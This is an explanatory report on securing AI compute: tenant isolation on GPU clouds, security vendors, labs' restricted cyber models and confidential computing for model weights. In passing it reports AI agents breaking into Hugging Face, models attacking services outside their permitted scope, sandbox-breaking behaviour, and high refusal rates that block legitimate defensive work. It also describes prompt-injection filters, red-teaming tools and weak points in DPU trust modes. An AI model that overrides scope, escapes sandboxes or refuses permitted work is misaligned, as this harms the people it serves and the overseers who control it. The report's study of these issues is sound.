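Checking every packet in software would be slow. According to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, the card's processor can examine only the first packet of a new connection, then write a rule into the card's switching hardware, which handles the remaining packets at full speed. When the card starts up, it blocks all of the server's traffic until its basic rules have loaded, so traffic can't pass unfiltered during a restart.

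The second network connects the GPUs during training. It often uses InfiniBand, which separates tenants differently, using partition keys (P_Keys). Two machines can communicate only if they hold a matching key. Each tenant should get its own key, but a default partition also contains every machine on the network. If a host gives a tenant a private key but forgets to remove that tenant's machines from the default partition, the key does little to isolate them, because the tenant can still find the other tenants' machines.

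Other InfiniBand keys protect the network's settings. The M_Key blocks unauthorised changes to network devices, and the SA_Key protects the central records of which machines belong to which partition. Without these keys, a tenant with root access might try to rewrite the partitions meant to confine it.

Some GPU servers also have NVLink, a very fast direct connection between GPUs that can extend across several machines. If two tenants share NVLink-connected equipment, the host has to partition NVLink as well. NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities* lists a separate mechanism for each of these networks, and the host has to keep them consistent. If a tenant gives up four servers and the host updates Ethernet but not InfiniBand, the next customer's servers could still be in the old tenant's InfiniBand partition.

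#### Management access and wiping

Hosts also have to keep tenants off the management network, which connects to every server's baseboard management controller. So NVIDIA's management software blocks the route from a server to its own controller and accepts commands only over a separate network.

When a tenant leaves, a careful host clears the memory, reloads or checks the firmware on every component, and reinstalls both the server's operating system and the DPU's software. Google fully power-cycles a bare-metal server between customers and confirms that the whole system's measurements match the expected values before anyone else can use it.

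NVIDIA has published a tool, the NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), that checks firmware, sets up DPUs and cleans servers between tenants. The first design principle in NVIDIA's *Overview* of the tool is "The machine is untrustworthy." This is a sensible assumption when the previous tenant has controlled the server for months.

### When the network card trusts the tenant

NVIDIA's DPU, however, trusts the server's administrator by default. This mode is called "host-trusted", where "host" means the server that contains the card, not the company that owns the server.

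That default makes sense in a company's own data centre, where the same staff look after both the server and the card. On a bare-metal cloud, the tenant administers the server, so the default gives the tenant the tools for maintaining the barrier meant to contain it.

The most powerful of these tools is RShim, the link into the card that SemiAnalysis found open on at least one server. The card holds the firewall rules and routing tables, so a tenant who replaced the card's software could change or remove them.

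NVIDIA's table of settings shows a second route. Unless the host has locked this option, an administrator can run a command on the server that makes the card act as an ordinary network adapter. On a BlueField-3, the card's processor is then inactive after the next reset. A tenant who did this would not need to alter the host's rules, because the computer enforcing them would be off. A host whose physical switches also separate tenants would still have some protection. But NVIDIA promotes its design as working without reconfiguring those switches, so some hosts may rely on the card alone to separate tenants.

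NVIDIA's stricter option, zero-trust mode, is meant for this situation. It disables RShim and restricts the loading of firmware from the server. It also stops the server from claiming control of the card's ports or reading its hardware counters and trace data. The host can turn the mode on or off only from the card's own operating system or management controller, not from the server. With the mode on, the tenant sees only a standard network card, according to NVIDIA.

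Hosts can still get this wrong. They can choose the restrictions individually, so a card may have some but not others. NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, the manual for the tool that applies them, explains that most take effect immediately but that disabling RShim requires a power cycle. A host that ran the command without the power cycle could believe the RShim link was closed when it was still open.

These details weaken CoreWeave's claim that no misconfiguration can affect its boundary. The boundary runs on separate hardware, but someone has to configure the trust mode on a BlueField card. CoreWeave does not say in its statement which mode its cards use. A customer could ask, and could check for the RShim link from inside a rented server, as SemiAnalysis does in its tests.

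AWS avoided this problem by making the main board subordinate to the Nitro Controller from the start. It could do this because it designed its cards only for renting servers to strangers, while NVIDIA sells its cards to many kinds of buyer. NVIDIA is moving in the same direction with its newer BlueField Astra design, which it says extends the DPU's control to the network between GPUs and keeps that control away from tenants' software.

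### Who supplies the parts

Neoclouds mostly build to NVIDIA's reference designs, which specify servers, networks and cards that work well together. SemiAnalysis says the designs effectively require BlueField-3 cards for outside connections and storage. The designs leave much of the software to the neocloud. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* uses OpenStack, an open-source system for running a cloud, as its example, and lets partners choose other suppliers for setting up servers and managing tenants.

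NVIDIA's *NCP Software Reference Guide* likewise leaves partner clouds to get security and isolation from software vendors or open-source tools. NVIDIA certifies the performance of these products, but that does little to help a neocloud judge whether they keep tenants apart.

Start-ups sell software to fill this gap. *DGX Enterprise Network Isolation with Netris* (Khomyakov, 2026) describes a product that lets the host define a tenant once and then sets matching boundaries on Ethernet, InfiniBand, NVLink and the DPUs. This is meant to prevent mismatches that can occur when the host updates each network separately. Armada's *Reference Architecture* describes existing tools for separating tenants as fragmented and presents a complete package that also covers storage and computing. Both companies profit from the difficulty they describe, but NVIDIA's own list of separate mechanisms supports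 their account.

A neocloud with good engineers may not need either product, because NICo is free and open source. According to NVIDIA's *What is NICo?*, the software handles network isolation and cleans servers between tenants.

| Part | Large cloud | Neocloud |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware checks | Its own chips, such as Nitro's security chip or Titan | Server and chip makers; NICo |
| Control of network and storage | Its own cards, such as Nitro or Azure Boost | NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs |
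| Virtual machine layer | Its own hypervisor | None on bare metal; otherwise open-source or bought software |
| Separation of the networks | Mostly its own software | NVIDIA's tools, or a start-up such as Netris |
| Setting up servers and tenants | Its own services | OpenStack, Kubernetes, NICo, or a package such as Armada's |
| GPUs and their drivers | NVIDIA, and in some cases its own AI chips | Mostly NVIDIA |

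The last row shows that large clouds depend on NVIDIA too. AWS can use Nitro to keep tenants away from its network controls, but it can't rewrite an NVIDIA GPU's firmware to fix a flaw.

Neoclouds depend on NVIDIA for far more, including early warning of security flaws. NVIDIA tells members of its early-notice programme about flaws before publishing them, so that members can have patches ready. SemiAnalysis urges neoclouds to join, because a host outside the programme learns of a flaw on the same day as attackers.

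Shared designs extend the benefit of a single fix to companies that couldn't afford to build their own Nitro. If NVIDIA changed the default trust mode, for example, every new neocloud using its cards would start out safer. But a flaw in the cards would affect competing neoclouds at the same time. A lab that splits its work between two of them to reduce its risk may find that both use the same card and firmware, with the same flaw.

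### What it costs to leave

Critics of built-in security argue that it ties customers to one cloud. A lab on AWS might encrypt its weights and have Amazon's key service release the key only after Nitro produces the right signed report. The lab would also write rules in AWS's identity system for each employee and program that may use the model. Any cloud can store the weights, but the reports, the key service and the rules work only on AWS. To move to Azure, the lab would have to rebuild and retest these controls, and a mistake could expose the weights.

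Large clouds also charge egress fees for moving data out, and Cisco lists these fees among customers' reasons for choosing neoclouds. The fees matter less for a single model than for training data, which can take up far more space. A customer has less influence when it asks its host to fix something if leaving would be slow and expensive.

If a lab uses several clouds and each has its own security features, the lab must either employ many specialists to learn and maintain every set or use only the features that all its hosts offer. The second option gives up some of the best protection that the large clouds have built.

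Large clouds reply that they are opening up their designs. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* announces that the company has published the firmware of its key-protection chip and an independent audit, partly to reduce reliance on any one vendor's protocols. Microsoft and Google both support Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks firmware and proves the chip's identity. If more chip makers adopt it, a lab could check machines at different clouds in much the same way. However, the lab's access rules and its links to the key service would still be specific to one cloud, so open firmware wouldn't make those parts portable.

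Customers can also buy security tools that work on several clouds, although Google has bought one of the best-known suppliers, Wiz.

Neoclouds have a fairly strong reply to concerns about lock-in. A lab that rents bare metal brings its own operating system and security software, and Slurm and Kubernetes work much the same everywhere, so moving to another neocloud takes fewer changes than moving between AWS and Azure. The lab is still tied to NVIDIA, because protections that use NVIDIA's cards will not work on Google's or Amazon's own AI chips.

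### Guards who work for a competitor

A lab that relies on Nitro or Titan depends on a rival to design the barrier, operate it and report whether it is working.

Wilson says AWS has no mechanism for any person or system to log into a Nitro server or read a customer's memory, and AWS has written its restrictions on staff access into its service terms. Google lists its own technicians and engineers among the threats its hardware must stop, and offers confidential computing to shut its administrators out. A cloud company that broke such promises could lose banks and governments as customers, as well as labs.

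The promises still depend on software that the host writes. AWS can update Nitro's firmware and hypervisor while customers' machines are running, so a fix reaches every customer quickly. A dishonest insider might use the same process to weaken the barrier by getting a bad update through AWS's checks, or a government might do so by compelling AWS to install one. The contract would help the lab claim damages afterwards, but only if the lab discovered the change.

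Outside inspection would reduce this risk. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties examine the Isolation Engine's source code and proofs. The lab would also need attestation, which it can check for itself, that its server is running the code the inspectors saw.

Most neoclouds have no frontier model of their own, so they have less reason to look at a tenant's weights. But their staff can also physically reach the servers, and few neoclouds have spent nearly as much as the large clouds on keeping staff out. Large clouds also protect better against ordinary thieves and careless fellow tenants, who are probably a bigger danger to a start-up with no security team than Amazon looking at its weights. A frontier lab has more to fear from a host that competes with it, and it has the engineers to check a neocloud's network cards before loading its weights.

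## The case for independent security companies, and the labs as their rivals

Few customers have engineers like a frontier lab's, so most have to trust their suppliers' security claims or pay an independent security company to check them. These companies don't sell models or computing power, so they lose little by reporting that a lab's safeguards fail or that a cloud has not kept its tenants apart. A bank that uses two clouds and three models can also buy one product that covers all of them.

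Suppliers sometimes try to soften unwelcome findings. In tests in 2025, SemiAnalysis found that it could see other machines on a provider's network from a cluster it was using. After SemiAnalysis published this, the provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or rephrase the sentence, saying it could damage the brand. SemiAnalysis refused, but a company that resold the provider's GPUs might well have agreed.

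Specialist security companies have a different conflict of interest, because they sell protection against the dangers they describe. Customers need to know what a product does before they can judge the seller's warning.

### What the specialists sell

Suppose the bank from the earlier example builds an assistant that reads loan applications. It could buy a filter such as Lakera Guard. The bank's software would send each piece of text to Lakera's service before the model reads it. The service reports whether the text looks like an attempt to override the assistant's instructions, and the bank's software decides whether to block it. The filter estimates this from the wording, so it will miss some attacks and flag some honest applications. Using it also gives one more company access to the loan files.

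Wiz looks for mistakes in how a customer has set up its cloud accounts. The customer gives Wiz permission to read the settings, and Wiz lists the machines, their software and what each user or program can access. It then looks for dangerous combinations, such as an out-of-date server that can also open the store holding the customer's data. Wiz can see only what the cloud lets a customer see, which doesn't include the host's firmware.

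Red-teaming companies attack a system with its owner's permission. Promptfoo's software asks the bank's developers what their assistant is for, generates hostile requests tailored to that purpose, sends them to the assistant and has another model grade the answers. Developers can repeat the test whenever they change the assistant. Promptfoo gives away the basic tool and charges businesses for a fuller version. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, instead tests the models themselves for the labs that build them. The labs pay Irregular, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

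A bank that doesn't want any supplier to read its files could choose private inference. Tinfoil, a start-up, runs openly published models inside confidential-computing hardware. The bank's software checks the hardware's signed report and then encrypts each request so that only the protected memory can decrypt it.

If the assistant can act as well as read, the bank also has to control what it can access. Auth0, which belongs to the identity company Okta, keeps users' access tokens (temporary digital passes) in a store outside the agent. When the agent needs to check a calendar, it receives a short-lived token for that calendar instead of the user's password. For riskier actions, the software can make the agent wait for the user's approval by phone. But an agent with permission to send email can still be tricked into sending the wrong email.

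### The flaw in NVIDIA's software

In 2025, Wiz found a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs. The finding is good evidence for the specialists. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the danger was greatest where customers ran their own containers on shared machines, because a malicious customer could have stolen or altered everyone else's data and models. SecurityWeek reports that NVIDIA rated the flaw critical, at 9.0 out of 10, and listed data leaks and tampering among its possible effects.

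Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published its own account two days later. NVIDIA could not install its fix on other companies' machines, so the clouds had to upgrade their managed services, and customers had to upgrade any affected servers they ran themselves. SemiAnalysis still found vulnerable machines at several neoclouds in 2026.

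The same researchers had found a similar flaw in the toolkit a year earlier, and had used such flaws to reach customer data at the hosting companies Replicate and DigitalOcean. A firm that examines many suppliers can notice that they keep making the same mistake, and can also profit from reporting it. Wiz's announcement, for example, includes a search that its customers can use to find affected machines.

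By the time Wiz published, Google had already agreed to buy it.

### Who bought the specialists

Larger companies have bought many of the best-known specialists. The table gives the dates and prices that the buyers announced.

| Buyer | Company bought | Main product | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Model testing and filtering | August 2024 | Not disclosed |
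| Google | Wiz | Cloud configuration checks | March 2025 (completed March 2026) | $32 billion |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Scanning and testing of models | April 2025 (completed July 2025) | Not disclosed |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | Filtering and testing | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Check Point | Lakera | Filtering | September 2025 | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Red-teaming | March 2026 | Not disclosed |

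Wiz has lost the most independence from the cloud providers. It still checks customers' settings on AWS and Azure, and Google has promised to keep it available there, but Google owns Wiz and competes with both. An AWS customer that uses Wiz gives a Google subsidiary a detailed map of its systems and their weak points. Wiz can publish flaws in NVIDIA's or Amazon's products as freely as before, but its researchers would find it harder to publish a serious flaw in Google's own cloud, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had withheld one.

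Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, F5 and Check Point sell network and security products and don't train frontier models. The companies they own, Robust Intelligence, Protect AI, CalypsoAI and Lakera, can therefore still criticise the labs' models without harming a sister product. They are less free to criticise their owners' equipment, such as the switches Cisco sells to AI data centres. Customers may also find that a filter they bought separately gradually becomes part of a package that works best with the owner's other products.

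OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a more direct conflict of interest, because businesses use Promptfoo to test OpenAI's models and compare them with competitors'. OpenAI said it would keep the free version going, which helps because anyone can read the code, see which attacks it tries and add any that OpenAI leaves out. But OpenAI now pays Promptfoo's staff, who used to be free to embarrass it, and decides which tests they work on.

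A security company without its own model may depend on a lab for one. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks both use OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted security models, on terms the labs set.

### What the labs sell

Frontier labs now sell security products themselves. Anthropic's Claude Security, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), looks for flaws in a code repository the customer selects. For each flaw, it reports the type, the severity, the model's confidence and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. Users can't give the model other instructions, so they can't ask it to write an attack.

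Claude Security runs on Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models for cybersecurity. Anthropic charges customers only for the text the model processes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A start-up selling a similar scanner on the same model would have to pay those prices and add its own margin, while Anthropic only has to cover the cost of running the model.

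OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, a set of security products and access programmes. OpenAI says its add-on for Codex, its programming agent, can scan code continuously, investigate warnings from a customer's other security tools and prepare patches for review. A second part of the add-on carries out authorised attacks.

Labs can also search software on a scale few start-ups could afford. OpenAI launched a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), the model wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. OpenAI says it does such work on open-source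 software for free.

Security companies still have knowledge of their customers' systems that the labs lack. A list of flaws protects a customer only after someone works out which ones matter on that customer's systems and installs the fixes. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) gives this as the reason for working with partners who already know their customers' systems. The 16 partners it names include CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, Accenture and IBM. Nearly all are large, established companies, so a new start-up may have to compete with both the lab and its partners.

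### Project Glasswing and the count of flaws

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic lists AWS, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

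In June Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations, from over 15 countries, access to Mythos. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* says the new group included organizations from power, water and healthcare, which had been underrepresented. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the first partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Outsiders have had trouble checking such totals, because companies don't publish a flaw until they have fixed it. On 22 May Anthropic published a ledger of the flaws it discloses, but Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found that the company then did not update it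 for about three months.

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis compared the number of CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) reported by Glasswing members with the number reported by similar organisations outside the project. After the project began, members' reports rose significantly compared with both the year before and the outside organisations. The result held when SemiAnalysis varied the method of comparison.

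It gives two reasons for caution. Members have an incentive to report many fixes, because doing so advertises that Anthropic chose them. SemiAnalysis also ran many other tests that showed nothing, and anyone who runs enough tests will get a significant result by chance. Even if the rise is real, it shows that members are publishing more flaws, which is only indirect evidence that their software is safer.

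SemiAnalysis found no clear change almost everywhere else. It had expected a surge in reported vulnerabilities in PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, whose source code anybody can search with an AI model. The quarterly totals showed no surge for these projects, or for NVIDIA's GPU driver and CUDA programming software. The Linux kernel was on course for a record August since it began issuing its own CVE numbers, but its June total was about average, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

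Reports did rise across NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software as a whole. SemiAnalysis thinks this is most likely because developers are changing the software faster and more people are using it. Some developers may also be introducing new bugs by using AI to write code. NVIDIA is a Glasswing partner, so the project could account for part of the rise, but the totals aren't broken down by cause.

Several things could hide a real improvement. People have to confirm each report, and they already have more reports than they can handle. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that by early June, software maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them. If that is roughly right, most of the discoveries had not yet led to a fix that anybody could install. SemiAnalysis also suggests that developers may see little point in the CVE process when other people's models will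 find the same bug within days, but it looked for signs that engineers were skipping the process and found none.

The figures predate GPT-6 Cyber, whose Linux work included 304 critical findings that OpenAI sent to maintainers with proposed patches, so a 2027 count could be quite different.

### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI release their strongest models in a general version that blocks much security work, and relax the blocks for customers they have vetted. Claude Fable 5.2, which is widely available, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted organisations. The main terms as of late 2026 were:

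| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Individual approval covers one person |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 users; reviewed with the US government |
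| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Little or no effect on the newest models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised attacks and research | Organisations | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an organisation seeking Red Team Access to attest that it runs background checks, controls its outgoing network traffic and uses phishing-resistant logins. A security firm must also offer some evidence of its work. Credit for finding one recent CVE is enough, which is a fairly low bar for a skilled start-up. A firm with no such evidence needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

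Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients must apply again for each service or product. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's staff run the model and hand over finished work, and defensive products whose users can't instruct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic therefore decides which products its competitors in security can build on Mythos. It may also withdraw their access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

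OpenAI's standard Daybreak terms prohibit any use on behalf of customers and refer security firms to the partner programme instead. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the programme began in June and was the first to let security vendors put OpenAI's less restricted models into their own products. Partners give their customers the results but not access to the model.

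Daybreak Blue approval has become less useful with each new generation of models. It reduces refusals with GPT-6 Sol, but with GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra it does so only inside an organisation that also has Red approval. It makes no difference with the GPT-6.2 models. This fits OpenAI's policy of stronger safeguards for stronger models, but individual researchers can't apply for Red, so Blue approval helps them only with older models.

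Vetted users give up some privacy as well. Anthropic keeps Mythos requests and answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse. A security firm's records may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet, so they would be useful to anyone who stole them. Anthropic is preparing a version that stores the records in the customer's own cloud, and some customers already have exemptions.

A firm that builds on a lab's model can also lose access to it for reasons neither company controls. In 2026, US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic then restored access for some US organisations with the government's approval.

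### Refusals and the reasons for them

Labs restrict these models because the skill used to find and fix flaws can also be used to exploit them. In June 2026 Anthropic said it knew of no AI developer with safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level hacking ability. By August it had released Fable with blocks on such work, and argued that most of the remaining risk came from direct access. A criminal who can talk to the model can try to steer it, while someone who receives only a finished patch has much less to work with. This reasoning is sound within limits, but it also favours Anthropic's own product.

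OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also warns that a model with fewer safeguards may do harm through misalignment, by pursuing aims its users didn't intend, as well as through misuse. OpenAI published this less than a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It has since reported that, in its own tests without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking services outside the permitted scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

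Defenders complain that the blocks stop them too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had met high refusal rates across the frontier models, and OpenAI concedes that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. Its own test used requests for advanced attack techniques, which authorised testers need as well as criminals:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
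|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue approval made almost no difference on this kind of work. It was never meant to cover most of these techniques, but a defender often has to reproduce an attack to check whether a patch works. Escape, a start-up that tests software by attacking it, says that building offensive tools is its whole business. Anthropic blocks that work by default and lets vetted companies apply to do it.

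SemiAnalysis ran into the same problem while confirming known flaws for neoclouds. Fable refused to answer even simple security questions. GPT-5.6 Sol helped at first, then began to refuse too. The testers wrote most of the code by hand or with openly published models, which they found less capable.

Security firms say that criminals face no such limits. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that attackers had never waited for permission to use powerful AI. The Vanguard USA reports that researchers have a similar complaint about Daybreak Blue, because attackers can use open models with the guardrails removed.

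The complaint is partly right. Two of the open models that SemiAnalysis used, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, also often refused to build working exploits. DeepSeek V4 was more willing but sometimes produced code that didn't work. An attacker can remove an open model's refusals, as Jeffrey's group did with Llama 2, but the model is still weaker than Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber. The restrictions therefore probably hold attackers back for now. They also hold back unvetted defenders, and the benefit will shrink as open models improve. In June Anthropic expected other companies to release models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly with fewer protections.

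Labs can hinder defenders less by making the blocks more precise. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. Anthropic has an interest in both claims, and the drop in blocks alone doesn't show whether the model now lets more attackers through.

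Vetting also takes time that a company under attack doesn't have. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team reviews. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days. According to SemiAnalysis, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to make sense of the attack because Anthropic's models refused to help. A security team that expects to need a restricted model in an emergency has to apply beforehand.

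## Whether hardware can remove the need to trust the host

A lab would have less reason to inspect a neocloud, or to worry about renting from a rival, if the host could run a model without being able to read it. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, would make this possible. But according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it is not yet practical at the scale and speed that AI models need. Confidential computing is a compromise, because the machine still decrypts the model and the data, but only inside protected memory.

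### How a model gets into protected memory

The protected area is usually a whole virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware protects it, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how it obtains the key to a model. For the lab that rents from a neocloud and sells to a bank, the steps would be:

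1. The lab encrypts its weights and uploads them to the neocloud's ordinary storage. The neocloud can copy the file but can't use it.
2. The neocloud starts the protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never receive. It also calculates a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, which encrypts its connection to the processor and turns off debugging tools that could reveal its memory.
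4. The processor and the GPU each sign a report of their state, using secret keys that trace back to their manufacturers. The virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys and adds the public one to its report.
5. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with values that the lab has approved.
6. If everything matches, a key service encrypts the key to the weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it over.
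7. The virtual machine decrypts that key, and then the weights, inside its protected memory.

All these messages cross the neocloud's network, so the neocloud can copy them. The copies are useless to it, because the private key that opens the message in step 6 never leaves the virtual machine.

The bank can encrypt its loan files so that only the checked machine can decrypt them, as Tinfoil's customers do with their requests. In a simpler design, the host's service decrypts the files at its edge and passes them to the protected machine. The weights stay secret, but the host can read the bank's data.

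Hosts can keep their usual control software. In NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes, the host still decides where each job runs, but every job gets its own small protected virtual machine.

### Who should check the reports and hold the keys

The lab should control the release of the key to its weights, and the bank should check the machine before sending any data. The neocloud should do neither. A host that also ran the key service could release the key to itself, and NVIDIA describes theft by the infrastructure owner as the biggest risk for a company that supplies a model.

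Even so, the host's key service is the most convenient choice, because the large clouds' key services can already check reports from their own protected machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that outsiders could exploit it too. An attacker who took over the lab's administrator account at the cloud could change the rule for releasing the key, then decrypt the weights without touching the protected machine.

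A lab can instead run the key service on its own computer, outside the neocloud. It then has to secure that computer and write the software that checks the reports, and a bug in that software could let a false report through. For extra safety, the lab can keep the service offline except when a server needs to load the model.

The strictest option is to create the key inside the protected memory and never let it out. RAND's 2024 study of weight security calls for this at SL4 and SL5, the top two levels of its scale, which cover attacks by states. This option is hard to build because some protected machines have nowhere to store a key permanently, so they would lose it when they shut down.

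The bank could hire an independent verifier. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says the Canadian AI lab uses Intel Trust Authority to check the reports for its private service. The company running the machines then doesn't do the checking, though Intel may be checking its own processors.

#### Knowing what the program does

A valid report identifies the program that is running, but it doesn't show what the program does. The lab could write a program that loads the model, answers the bank's questions and secretly sends a copy of each loan file back to the lab, and every signature would still be correct.

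Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting everyone with something to lose read the program's source code, and making the build reproducible, so that anybody who compiles the code gets exactly the same program. The bank, or an auditor it hires, could then compile the published code and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the report. Sharing the code needn't reveal anything about the model, because the program loads the weights and the model's design separately, as encrypted data.

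NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* asks for less. It says the companies can agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code. It accepts that code handling customers' data may still need a source review or an outside audit. For the bank, published code is the better option. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* likewise argues that the checks must work for both the owner of the data and the owner of the model.

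When the lab releases a fix for a flaw in its program, it also has to remove the old version's fingerprint from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker who controls the host could start the old version, which would pass every check, and use the flaw to steal the weights.

### The companies behind one signed report

| Part | Who makes or runs it |
|---|---|
| Protected processor | AMD (SEV-SNP) or Intel (TDX) |
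| Protected GPU, and the service that checks its report | NVIDIA |
| Server and its firmware | A server maker such as Dell |
| Protected virtual machines for rent | Clouds such as Google, Microsoft and AWS |
| Program that runs the model | The lab, often with open-source software such as vLLM |
| Combined checking, key release and packaging | Specialists such as Fortanix and Red Hat |

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a tested system with a Dell server, an AMD processor, an NVIDIA GPU and Fortanix software. Fortanix checks the processor's report through the chip maker or Microsoft and the GPU's report through NVIDIA. It then combines the results in one certificate, so that a genuine GPU report isn't enough if the processor is unprotected.

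More companies are now involved in checking a system. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, notes that early systems could often keep the cloud provider largely out of this check. In today's systems, processors, GPUs, firmware and parts supplied by the cloud provider may all contribute evidence to it. A lab that wants to stop trusting its neocloud has to trust several manufacturers instead. Most of them have no interest in any one lab's weights, but a secret flaw in any of their products could affect customers at many hosts.

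### Systems in use

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple built the service on its own chips and publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it. NVIDIA now says its GPUs will help expand the service, which would make Apple also rely on another company's hardware protection. Google's Private AI Compute offers a similar closed environment for its Gemini models, running on Google's own AI chips.

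| System | Who supplies the model | Who runs the machines | Whom it is meant to keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Apple | Apple's own staff |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google | Google | Google's own staff |
| Azure confidential GPU machines | The customer | Microsoft | Microsoft's administrators |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | A model provider | An infrastructure provider | Both of them, and Cohere |
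| SpaceXAI's models on Dell equipment | SpaceXAI | The customer | The customer (from the weights) |

Apple and Google own both their models and the machines that run them, so each company only has to protect users from itself. A lab on a neocloud has a harder problem because it must protect its weights from the host, which is a separate company.

Microsoft's machines, which combine AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, are closer to what the lab needs. Google Cloud rents out a similar machine with an Intel processor and a single H100. That H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model from the copying example would need at least 13 of them. A frontier lab therefore needs protection that covers many GPUs at once. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation can encrypt the traffic between the GPUs in a server.

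Cohere's *Security Model* lists the companies that could normally read a customer's request: the infrastructure provider, whoever runs the serving software, the model provider and Cohere itself. Cohere's product is meant to prevent all of them from reading it. The online essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a company that can't read its users' requests also can't hand them over under a subpoena.

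SpaceXAI and Dell instead use the technology to protect a model from the customer. They place the model on the customer's premises, where the customer keeps its data and the hardware is supposed to keep the weights hidden. NVIDIA presents this to labs as a way to reach customers who won't send data to an outside service. A bank with such a system would no longer need the neocloud, but the lab would have to worry about the bank, which would now be the host.

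Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a proposed design, which does not describe how Anthropic actually runs Claude. The design covers a model only while it is answering requests. Unencrypted copies may exist elsewhere during training and before the lab encrypts the finished weights. Anthropic and Pattern Labs warn that an insecure backup would defeat the whole system.

### What protection costs in speed

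Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from almost no loss to more than a third of a machine's output.

| Work | GPUs | Output lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | One H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Answering | One H100 | 15–17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Answering, unmodified software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
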